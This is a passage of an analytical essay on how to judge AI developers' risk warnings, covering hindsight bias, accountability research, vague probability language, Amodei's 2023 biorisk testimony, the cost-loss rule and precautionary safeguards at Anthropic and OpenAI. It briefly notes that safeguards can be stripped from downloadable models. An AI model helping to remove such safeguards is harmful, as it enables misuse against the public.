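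These results do not show that the inferences were sensible. People may think Garmess more negligent because of hindsight bias, or they may blame him first and then call him negligent to justify it, as the psychologist Mark Alicke's rival theory holds. The flood experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that sensible inference is part of the explanation but not all of it. When readers were given the expert's figure of 5%, the clear differences in perceived negligence disappeared, which is what we would expect if they had been filling a gap in their information. But some extra blame remained, and missing information cannot easily explain it.

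Nobes and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people thought someone who caused an accident was equally negligent whether they were told she had been careless or were told nothing about how careful she had been. If people treat warnings the same way, they will assume that a developer that publishes nothing about its tests did not do any.

### Can "it was reasonable at the time" excuse anything?

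The main objection to judging warnings by the evidence behind them is that a developer can always claim to have had good reasons. Intelligence agencies have the same problem because they also base warnings on secret evidence. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares process accountability, which means judging intelligence analysts by how they reached a conclusion, with outcome accountability, which means judging them by whether they were right.

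Tetlock and Mellers list several excuses forecasters can use when they turn out to be wrong. One is the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, which holds that overestimating an enemy is much less dangerous than underestimating one. Another is that the prediction was sound until people acted on it and prevented the harm, as some say of the millennium computer bug. A forecaster can also claim to have been wrong only about the timing. An AI developer could use all of these excuses, and since each is sometimes true, nobody can dismiss them in advance.

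Process accountability can also become a ritual, in which analysts focus on looking rigorous and reviewers miss errors because they all think alike. But people can manipulate outcomes too. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Forecasters can improve their accuracy scores by choosing easy questions.

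Judging warnings by single outcomes may also change later warnings without improving them. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted American intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 2001, and later for reporting Iraqi weapons that did not exist. An agency blamed for a miss starts to warn on weaker evidence, and one blamed for a false alarm waits for stronger evidence. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. By the same reasoning, penalising AI developers for every warning that doesn't come true would make them slower to warn but no better at judging danger.

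Tetlock and Mellers complained in 2011 that the agencies had never tested whether analysts who followed the approved methods were more accurate. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues later tested the two kinds of accountability in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). They randomly divided 1,850 volunteers into three groups for a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All three groups had the same training in good forecasting methods.

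The researchers scored the first group on process. Half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the group's written reasoning. They scored the second group only on accuracy and the third on both, weighted equally. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which compares the stated probabilities with what happened and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The table shows the score for each group's averaged forecasts, and how often people who read a group's explanations changed their own forecasts.

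| Scored on | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The forecasters scored on accuracy did best, although the gap was small when the researchers compared individuals rather than group averages. Individuals in the process and accuracy groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones, probably because they learned from their results. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their minds improved their forecasts by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A persuasive explanation is therefore not a good guide to a forecast's accuracy, which should worry anyone who wants to judge warnings by their reasons alone.

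The experiment doesn't justify judging a single warning by what happened next. The accuracy group gave probabilities on dozens of questions with clear answers and got feedback about three times a month. AI developers issue far fewer warnings, often without a probability or deadline. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgment on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made it worse. Warnings about AI disasters are politically charged, and chance may play a large part in whether they come true.

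The group that was scored on both came close to the accuracy group and was nearly as persuasive as the process group. This suggests recording the reasons for a warning when it is made and still scoring the warning against the outcome afterwards. People could then check a developer's claim that its warning was reasonable at the time. The company that tested nothing before announcing a 10% chance of a blackout could not defend itself this way, because it would have no test results to show. A developer may have a good reason to keep its evidence secret, as in December 2026. But if no outsider has seen that evidence, the public has little reason to accept the developer's word that it was strong.

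### Luck and blame

Some people accept that an outcome is no evidence of a decision's quality but still think it affects how much blame someone deserves. Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*. In an essay published in 1979, Thomas Nagel compares two drivers who have been equally careless about their brakes. One of them kills a child who runs into the road, and people blame that driver far more, although neither driver could control whether a child appeared. Nagel thought that people should answer only for what they control, but that applying this principle strictly would leave almost nothing to blame anyone for, and he left the conflict unresolved.

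Under Nagel's principle, two developers that give the same warning on the same evidence deserve the same praise or blame, even if only one of the predicted harms occurs. Baron and Hershey offer a practical reason to consider the outcome when punishing someone. It is usually hard to find out what the person knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. This reason weakens as outsiders see more of the developer's evidence.

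Bernard Williams (1981) was more interested in how people should regard their own actions. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own deserves no blame, but Williams thought there would be something wrong with a driver who felt no worse about it than a passer-by. He called the driver's special regret *agent-regret*. Suppose a developer delays a useful medical model for six months because of a well-founded warning, and the model turns out to be harmless. On Williams's view, the developer need not apologise for its judgment, but the people who run it should still regret the harm the delay caused patients.

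## What must a warning state before it can be judged?

Before people can praise or blame a developer for a warning, they have to agree on what it warned of. Take the companies that each announced a 10% chance that somebody would use their new model to black out a city within the year. Suppose that in November a hacker, working partly with one of the models, cuts the power to a single suburb for ten minutes. The warning's wording would support both the company's claim that it was right and its critics' reply that no city went dark.

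A more careful company might have written: "If we release the model without its cybersecurity filter, there is a 10% chance that somebody will use it before 31 December to cut off power to at least 100,000 people for an hour." This version has five parts that people can check or score.

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Somebody uses the model to cut off power | Nobody knows what to look for |
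| Threshold of severity | At least 100,000 people, for an hour | The company counts a small power cut as the harm, and critics don't |
| Period | Before 31 December | The warning can never fail, because the harm may still come |
| Conditions | The company releases the model without its filter | If the company keeps the filter, nobody can tell whether the warning still applies |
| Probability | 10% | One reader thinks a quiet year refutes the warning, and another thinks the company expected one |

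The 2023 statement on extinction named an event but gave no period, probability or condition. Hubinger gave an event, a period and a probability, but did not say whether he was assuming that companies would take precautions. In his remark about a swarm of agents, Amodei gave a period and a condition, but said "might" instead of giving a probability.

When a warning sets no threshold for what counts as the event, readers who interpret the event differently can seem to disagree about its probability. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) discusses a sentence in which the United Nations climate panel called it "very unlikely" that an ocean current system would undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Two readers may differ over that sentence because they interpret "very unlikely" differently, or because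 they have different ideas of what is large and abrupt.

### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, had about 65% in mind, but the official had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

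Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people gave a figure within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of analysts giving a figure close to 75%. Agreement was 60% for "could" and 49% for "serious possibility", so neither met it.

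"May" just passed, with 73% of analysts putting it close to 50%. Fifty percent is strangely high for a word people often use about remote dangers, and the method may partly explain it. When people marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so anyone who thought a word covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%.

"Could" is also ambiguous because, as Kent notes, it can express either a possibility or a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they might do so, or only that they know how. Similarly, "this model could help someone make a pathogen" may be a harm claim about what people will do or a capability claim about the model.

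"Substantial risk" is no clearer. When Wark asked what share of something a "substantial" portion was, 36% of respondents thought no figure would fit, and the most common answer among the rest was 20% to 50%. "Risk" can refer to the size of the harm as well as its probability. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) criticise a 1964 estimate for similarly describing the threat to American spy planes as "significant" and growing. They want analysts to state the likelihood and the consequences separately. Otherwise, analysts may use "substantial risk" for both a 2% chance of a million deaths and a 40% chance of a modest loss.

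The climate panel tried to solve the problem by publishing definitions. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers sentences taken or adapted from a report and asked what probabilities the panel had intended. A quarter put "very likely" below 70%. The median answer for "very unlikely" was 33% among people who saw no figures beside the words, although some of them could look up the panel's definitions at any time, and 17% among people who saw figures in the sentence itself.

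A later survey found the same tendency in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) explains in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that nearly 11,000 people took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC defined them, or 40% when the figures appeared beside the phrases. So if a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 5%, many readers may think it means something closer to 33%. If nothing happens, those readers will think the developer exaggerated.

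Misunderstandings of this kind can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how America's military chiefs privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion.

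Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994 expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even" as numbers. Another 70 discussed several possible outcomes without indicating even roughly how likely each was.

### Can anyone score the words anyway?

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, argue that intelligence analysts' accuracy can be checked even when they use words like "probably" and "may", although some scholars have concluded that such words make this impossible. With a large collection of estimates, a researcher can check whether events that analysts called "likely" happened more often than events they called "unlikely". The researcher can also ask several readers to put a figure on each phrase, then average their figures and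 compare them with what happened. Averaging works for a large collection but doesn't help much with a single warning, because it shows what readers understood rather than what the author meant.

Exact percentages can contain information that vaguer language loses, despite the common objection that figures give guesses a false air of precision. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts that volunteers had made about world events, rounded them to imitate vaguer language, and compared the accuracy before and after. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", raised the average error score by 31%. Using three categories raised it by 12%, and using seven raised it by less than 2%, so seven well-defined phrases would have kept most of the information. The best forecasters lost far more accuracy than the others. But the volunteers made these forecasts an average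 of 76 days before the questions closed, so the result may not hold for forecasts about the next decade.

A stated figure can still be wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that they were overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. Researchers could measure both the overconfidence and the improvement because the officials' answers could be scored.

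Kent allowed one exception. If something is important but there is no basis for giving odds, he thought an analyst should call it "possible", without an adjective such as "serious", so that readers know to prepare for it. A developer may also have no basis for giving odds. Its warning can still be useful, but the developer can't later claim credit for accuracy, and critics can't fairly call the warning a failed prediction. Kent was harsher about phrases that sound like an estimate but let the writer avoid responsibility for making one.

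### The Senate testimony of July 2023

One of Amodei's earlier warnings, whose period has now ended, shows how much judging a warning depends on its wording. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 about Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that the systems he expected in two to three years would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". He attached a condition to this warning, which applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

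The period is the clearest part. It ended in July 2025 if read as two years from the hearing, and in July 2026 if read as three. Amodei was more precise here than many forecasters are. When Wark asked analysts about "the next few years", they could not agree whether it meant up to three, four or five.

Amodei gave the probability only as "a substantial risk". If he meant something like Wark's 20% to 50%, the development he feared was at most as likely as not. He based the warning on what he called a straightforward extrapolation. By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or about 180- to 8,000-fold over three years. But nobody knew how much growth a model would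 need before it could supply every missing step, so nobody could use the calculation to convert "substantial" into a percentage.

Amodei's phrase "fill in all the missing pieces" describes the event and is a claim about capability. The word "all" sets a rough threshold, but Amodei did not say how reliable the help had to be or who had to be able to use it. A beginner might need weeks of guidance on a step that a trained biologist could complete with a hint. The public version also left out which steps the study had examined, reasonably, because a list would be dangerous. Amodei offered senators a more detailed private briefing.

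In the next sentence, Amodei wrote that this "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack. That is still a claim about what people would be able to do. To make a claim about harm, he would have had to predict that somebody would carry out such an attack, and he gave no probability or date for one. But he also spoke of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security over the next two to three years, which a listener could easily have taken as a forecast of harm.

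The condition is the hardest part to apply because "appropriate" is a matter of opinion and Amodei did not say who had to put the guardrails in place. He noted that Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse some dangerous requests, but he worried that less responsible people might build their own models, steal someone else's or adapt openly available ones. He asked Congress for tighter control of the supply of chips and models, compulsory safety tests before release, and funding for research on testing.

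Training a model to refuse a request does not necessarily remove its ability to answer, so a warning that a model is "able to" do something is ambiguous. If the warning refers to what a member of the public could get from the model, such training could make it false, but not if it refers to what the model could do with its safeguards switched off.

### How the warning changed in the retelling

Amodei's spoken warning differed from his written testimony. The written text includes a condition and refers only to technical capability. In the spoken sentence that Fox News quotes, Amodei left out the "if" and described AI systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Someone who heard him and someone who read the testimony could therefore disagree in good faith about what he had predicted.

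Others simplified Amodei's warning further. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report that day by saying Anthropic was warning that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons to irresponsible actors, though it gave the "substantial risk" wording lower down. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that several of them expected some of the worst biological dangers to arrive in two years, and that it might take less. Amodei had written that there was a substantial risk of models gaining an ability, but Blumenthal described when the dangers themselves would arrive, so checking Blumenthal's version against events does not test what Amodei wrote.

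### What had happened by July 2026

By 2025 there was strong evidence that AI models had much of the relevant knowledge. That year OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Anthropic and OpenAI put stricter biological safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would seriously help people with little training.

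A model can know the answers and still not be able to get a beginner through the work. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some using AI models and others only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The models in both studies were about a year old when Amodei's period ended, so neither study shows what the best models could do by then.

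The warning's condition applied to some models but not to others. The leading American companies had put guardrails on their own products, but Congress had not required safety tests, and developers had released capable models that anyone could download and strip of their safeguards. How the warning should be judged therefore depends on how its condition is read.

| Reading of the warning | Verdict at the end of July 2026 |
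|---|---|
| The best models, with safeguards off, have the expert knowledge that was missing in 2023 | Well supported, though no public test covers every step |
| A model can reliably take a beginner through every step | Not shown, and the 2025 trial is evidence against it for the models of that year |
| Any member of the public can get such help from a model that has appropriate guardrails | Outside the warning, which assumed that such guardrails were absent |
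| Somebody will carry out a large-scale biological attack with AI's help | No such attack is publicly known, but Amodei did not predict one |

The first reading is closest to the written sentence because it concerns what AI systems can do. The second is closer to Amodei's worry about a wider range of attackers. It would be unfair to call the warning false because there was no attack, and just as unfair for Anthropic to call it confirmed because models do well in examinations, when Amodei's words were "all the missing pieces".

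Amodei could have avoided much of this without revealing anything dangerous. He could have given, say, a 40% chance that by 25 July 2026 independent testers would find a model that, with its safeguards off, enabled most beginners to complete harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Testers could then have agreed on the tasks and pass mark in 2023.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

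A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and other essential services might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been a myth.

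The quiet New Year fits both explanations, but other evidence helps to distinguish them. Before the deadline, engineers set the clocks on test systems forward and watched unrepaired programs fail, so the fault was real. Some faults also escaped repair. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and put more than 150 of them in the wrong risk group for Down's syndrome.

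Critics such as the economist John Quiggin have pointed out that countries like Italy, which started late and spent little, did not suffer the disasters that others had paid to avoid. This is the best evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, though the comparison is imperfect because those countries may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for customers elsewhere. The narrow warning that unrepaired programs would mishandle the date was correct, but the broader warning that essential services would collapse without an enormous repair effort remains unproven.

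A developer that says "our warning worked" needs the same kinds of evidence. In the biological case, it would have to show that its models could have given dangerous help without safeguards, that people with harmful intentions tried to get that help, and that the safeguards stopped them. Records of blocked requests would be relevant, but many such requests come from students, researchers or curious people. The developer would also have to show that the warning led to the safeguards. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had introduced its first mitigations after discovering the risk and before the hearing, so they can be credited to the study but not to the public warning.

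Models that anyone can download offer a comparison, as Italy did. If people can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model that is nearly as capable as other companies' products, and still nobody carries out an attack, the safeguards on those products are unlikely to be the only reason. Perhaps few people want to commit such an attack, or the laboratory work remains too difficult.

Developers could make these claims easier to check by stating two probabilities in advance, one with the safeguard and one without it. Suppose the company in the blackout example gives a 10% chance of a blackout within a year without its filter and a 2% chance with it. The company keeps the filter, and no blackout happens that year. The chance of that result was 98% if the company was right about the filter and 90% if the filter was useless, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the filter worked.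 To find out, the company would need records of attacks that the filter stopped, or tests in which outside engineers tried the same attack with the filter on and off.

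## How probable must a harm be before a warning or precaution is reasonable?

A company may expect a filter to cut the chance of a blackout from 10% to 2%. Whether the filter is worth having also depends on how much damage a blackout would do, how much the filter costs to build and run, and how often it turns away honest users.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. With no precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. A precaution that costs *C* and removes a share *e* of that loss leaves (1 − *e*)*pL*, so the total with the precaution is *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. This is less than *pL* whenever *C* is less than *epL*. Dividing both sides by *eL* gives the rule, which is to take the precaution if

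*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, the harm would cost $5 billion, and the safeguard would halve the expected loss. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 2%, which is $50 million divided by $2.5 billion. If the developer's evidence indicates a 5% chance of harm, the expected loss is $250 million without the safeguard and $175 million with it, including the safeguard's cost. The developer is right to act, although 95 times in 100 nothing would have happened anyway and the $50 million will look wasted. A hundred such safeguards would cost $5 billion and prevent about $12.5 billion of damage.

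Under the rule, doing nothing can also be reasonable. If the evidence had pointed to a 1% chance of harm, the safeguard would have cost $50 million to prevent an expected $25 million of damage, so skipping it would have been the right decision even if the harm then happened. Weaker safeguards are harder to justify. If this one removed only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%.

Volcanologists use the same rule to plan evacuations. Wild and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, apply it to Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people on a volcanic field. They compare the economic loss per person from an evacuation with the value of a life, multiplied by the share of people who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted. The number of people evacuated doesn't affect the result, because the costs and the lives saved both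 rise in proportion to it. An earlier study of Auckland found a threshold of 1.43% for a six-month evacuation. Officials who followed it could easily evacuate a district that no eruption then reached. Wild and colleagues accept that an evacuation may be justified even if no eruption follows, and they list Guadeloupe in 1976 among the crises that ended quietly.

They also like that experts can set and review a threshold before a crisis, when nobody is under pressure. But somebody has to put a price on a life, and the threshold depends on the price they choose. The formula leaves out harms such as the stress of being evacuated. It also treats a 5% chance of losing $5 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $250 million, whereas people who could not recover from the larger loss might sensibly act at a lower probability.

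For a warning, *C* includes the money people spend and the worry they feel because of it, and *e* depends on whether they can do anything about the danger. A purely selfish developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the $5 billion loss would wait until the chance of harm reached 20% before buying the safeguard. Negligence law exists partly to make developers take account of the losses that others would bear.

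### What courts ask

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), held that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who takes no precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. This is the cost-loss rule for a precaution that would prevent the whole loss.

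Hand had no figures to put into his formula. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded and that in the haste of wartime somebody might well moor a barge carelessly. He also gave weight to the burden of keeping a bargee aboard, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required a bargee aboard only during daylight working hours and did not decide whether one was needed at night.

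Hand's test concerns what the owner did, so an owner who had never thought about the risk but kept a man on board would have passed it. The business judgment rule, which protects company directors from shareholder lawsuits, is almost the opposite because it mainly concerns how the directors decided. Courts do not second-guess a decision if the directors followed a rational process and considered the important information reasonably available to them. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), shareholders sued over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). Chancellor Chandler dismissed almost all of their claims. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), he saw them as an attempt to make directors pay for decisions that "in hindsight,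 turned out poorly". He allowed a claim that a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive wasted the company's money.

A developer could meet either standard and fail the other. One that ran no tests but happened to install a cheap, effective filter would satisfy Hand's formula. One that held six careful review meetings and then released its model without the filter might satisfy the business judgment rule. That rule suits AI disasters poorly, because shareholders choose to invest in a company and can vote out its directors, while most people a disaster would hurt have no such choice.

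The best-known legal statement against hindsight comes from the US Supreme Court's 1989 ruling in *Graham v. Connor* (reprinted by FindLaw). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop in Charlotte because the queue for orange juice was too long. Police found this suspicious, handcuffed him and injured him. The ruling requires courts to judge force by how things would have looked to a reasonable officer at the time, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The officer's motives do not affect whether the force was reasonable, though a footnote allows courts to consider ill will when deciding whether to believe the officer's account. Similarly, if an AI developer takes a precaution shortly before selling shares, the sale does not affect whether the precaution was reasonable, but it may be considered when deciding whether to believe the developer's account.

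Courts can avoid hindsight and still consider what happened before a decision. Some American courts had considered only the moment when an officer felt threatened, but in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court required them to consider all the circumstances. Law360's *Justices Say Context Matters When Evaluating Use Of Force* quotes Justice Kagan's explanation that earlier facts can affect how a reasonable officer would understand later ones. Similarly, someone reviewing a developer's decision could ask whether the company had dismissed worrying results months before the release.

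In securities cases, judges object to "fraud by hindsight", a phrase Judge Henry Friendly used in 1978. Investors cannot show that managers lied merely by pointing to an optimistic statement and the bad news that followed. They need facts suggesting that the managers knew better when they spoke. *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) describes a hypothetical software company that promises a voice-recognition product in six months and misses the deadline. People learn from the delay that voice recognition is difficult, then assume the managers must have known this all along. People who see a year pass without a predicted harm could make the same mistake, concluding that the danger was small and that the developer knew it.

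Gulati and colleagues, who studied more than 300 opinions from 1978 to 2002, also concluded that judges misused the hindsight objection to dismiss cases early instead of using it to correct their own hindsight bias. Judges mostly applied it to investors' opening complaints, and they assumed that they could spot real fraud without being biased. An AI developer could misuse the objection in the same way, by dismissing every question about an old warning as hindsight before anyone has looked at the evidence.

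Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for advanced AI, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Strict liability (paying for harm however careful one was) tends to overlook those benefits. But Ramakrishnan would let some outcomes count as evidence of carelessness. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof. That makes sense when the developer holds most of the records.

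Ramakrishnan worries mainly that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. A company that tests its model and finds a 5% chance of disaster has produced evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, which it could have avoided by not testing. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

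### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The standard is for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 could do this, but wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and called its decision "a precautionary measure". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the danger as a novice terrorist, like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, making a far more destructive weapon.

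The wording reflects how Anthropic tests its models. Most of its tests can only rule a danger out. A model that does badly on them is below the threshold, but one that does well may also be below it. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold is harder and usually requires trials with people.

Anthropic ran one such trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports in the system card for Opus 4, a public record of the model's tests, that people with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had concluded in an earlier analysis that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Every participant also made critical errors.

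The result was therefore within Anthropic's own limit, and a critic could have said so on the day of the release. But the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Outside testers had also told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. On the other hand, writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion and whether tests like these measure the real danger.

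Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company admitted in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and said it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It argued that its previous models were "on the cusp" of the High level, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

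The test results were mixed. The agent answered four out of ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on the hardest virology questions. Seven experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

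*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the agent performed much like o3. If so, either OpenAI should have put the same safeguards on o3, or its evidence in July was weak. But Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

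The burden of both precautions was small compared with the harm of a biological attack. Anthropic expected its filters to need only moderate extra computing power, and it aimed them at a narrow range of weapons-related requests. The filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, but approved researchers could get exemptions, and the company could remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Anthropic also wanted to practice running the safeguards before a model clearly required them, and that practice would be useful even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

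### What "we cannot rule it out" can justify

Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack carried out with the help of either product, but this does not refute what the companies said, because they were describing what their tests had established by May and July 2025. An attack would have been unlikely even if the models could help, because few people attempt one and the safeguards were there to stop them. An internal result from before the release showing that Opus 4 was far below the threshold would be better evidence against Anthropic. If a later test showed this instead, the company would have reason to drop the safeguards, but its original decision could still have been reasonable.

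The statement is hard to refute partly because it contains so little information. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say it could not rule out a danger. The phrase fits a 40% chance as well as a one-in-a-million chance. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 as about ChatGPT agent, and a reader with only those words could not tell which model was more dangerous.

The cost-loss rule requires a probability. Suppose a biological attack would cost $1 trillion and a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in 10,000. That chance is the product of three others: that the model can give the necessary help, that somebody then tries to use it, and that the attempt succeeds. Suppose the last two are 1% and 10%. If the first is 20%, the chance of an attack is two in 10,000 and the safeguard is worthwhile.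 If it is only 5%, the chance of an attack is one in 20,000 and the safeguard costs too much. The developer could say "we cannot rule it out" in either case, so that statement is not enough to decide whether the safeguard is justified.

### Can a large enough loss justify any alarm?

The threshold falls as *L* grows. At a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the same $50 million safeguard would be worthwhile at odds of one in a million. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, the threshold falls to zero. A developer could then seemingly justify any alarm by describing a big enough catastrophe.

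A small chance of a huge loss can justify an expensive precaution. If good evidence put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in 1,000, it would be worth spending up to $500 million to halve that chance. But the evidence has to support the probability, and no test of an AI model can distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger. At such odds, the conclusion depends almost entirely on people's starting assumptions. They could just as easily assume a one-in-a-million chance that delaying the model would delay a cure for a pandemic, and the same reasoning would then lead them to release it.

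The volcanologists had a similar problem in Auckland. Their earlier forecasting method gave at least half the weight to background assumptions about where a new volcano might open. Once the chance of an eruption somewhere in the volcanic field reached about 31%, the whole field met the threshold for evacuation, regardless of where the instruments were detecting unrest. The threshold was so low, at 1.43%, that the background assumptions were enough to meet it. Wild and colleagues therefore tested versions that rely more on the instruments as the unrest grows.

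*C* should also include the harm done by needless alarms. An evacuation closes businesses and can disrupt supply chains far away. A false alarm may also make the next warning less effective, as the study of tornado deaths suggests. If repeated alarms meant that the $50 million measure prevented only a quarter of the expected loss instead of half, its threshold would double from 2% to 4%. A warning that gives people nothing useful to do prevents no loss, so a larger *L* does not help justify it.

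A probability that justifies one action may not justify another. The table uses invented costs for three responses to the same danger, a 5% chance of a $5 billion loss from a blackout.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss removed | Threshold | Worthwhile at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the test results to power companies | $1 million | 5% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Add a filter | $50 million | 50% | 2% | Yes |
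| Withhold the model for a year | $1 billion | 90% | 22% | No |

If the filter is already in place, withholding the model removes only a further 40% of the original loss, and the threshold for withholding it rises to 50%. So to justify an expensive measure, a developer has to show that the further loss it prevents, beyond what cheaper measures already prevent, is worth its cost, not just that the danger warrants some action.

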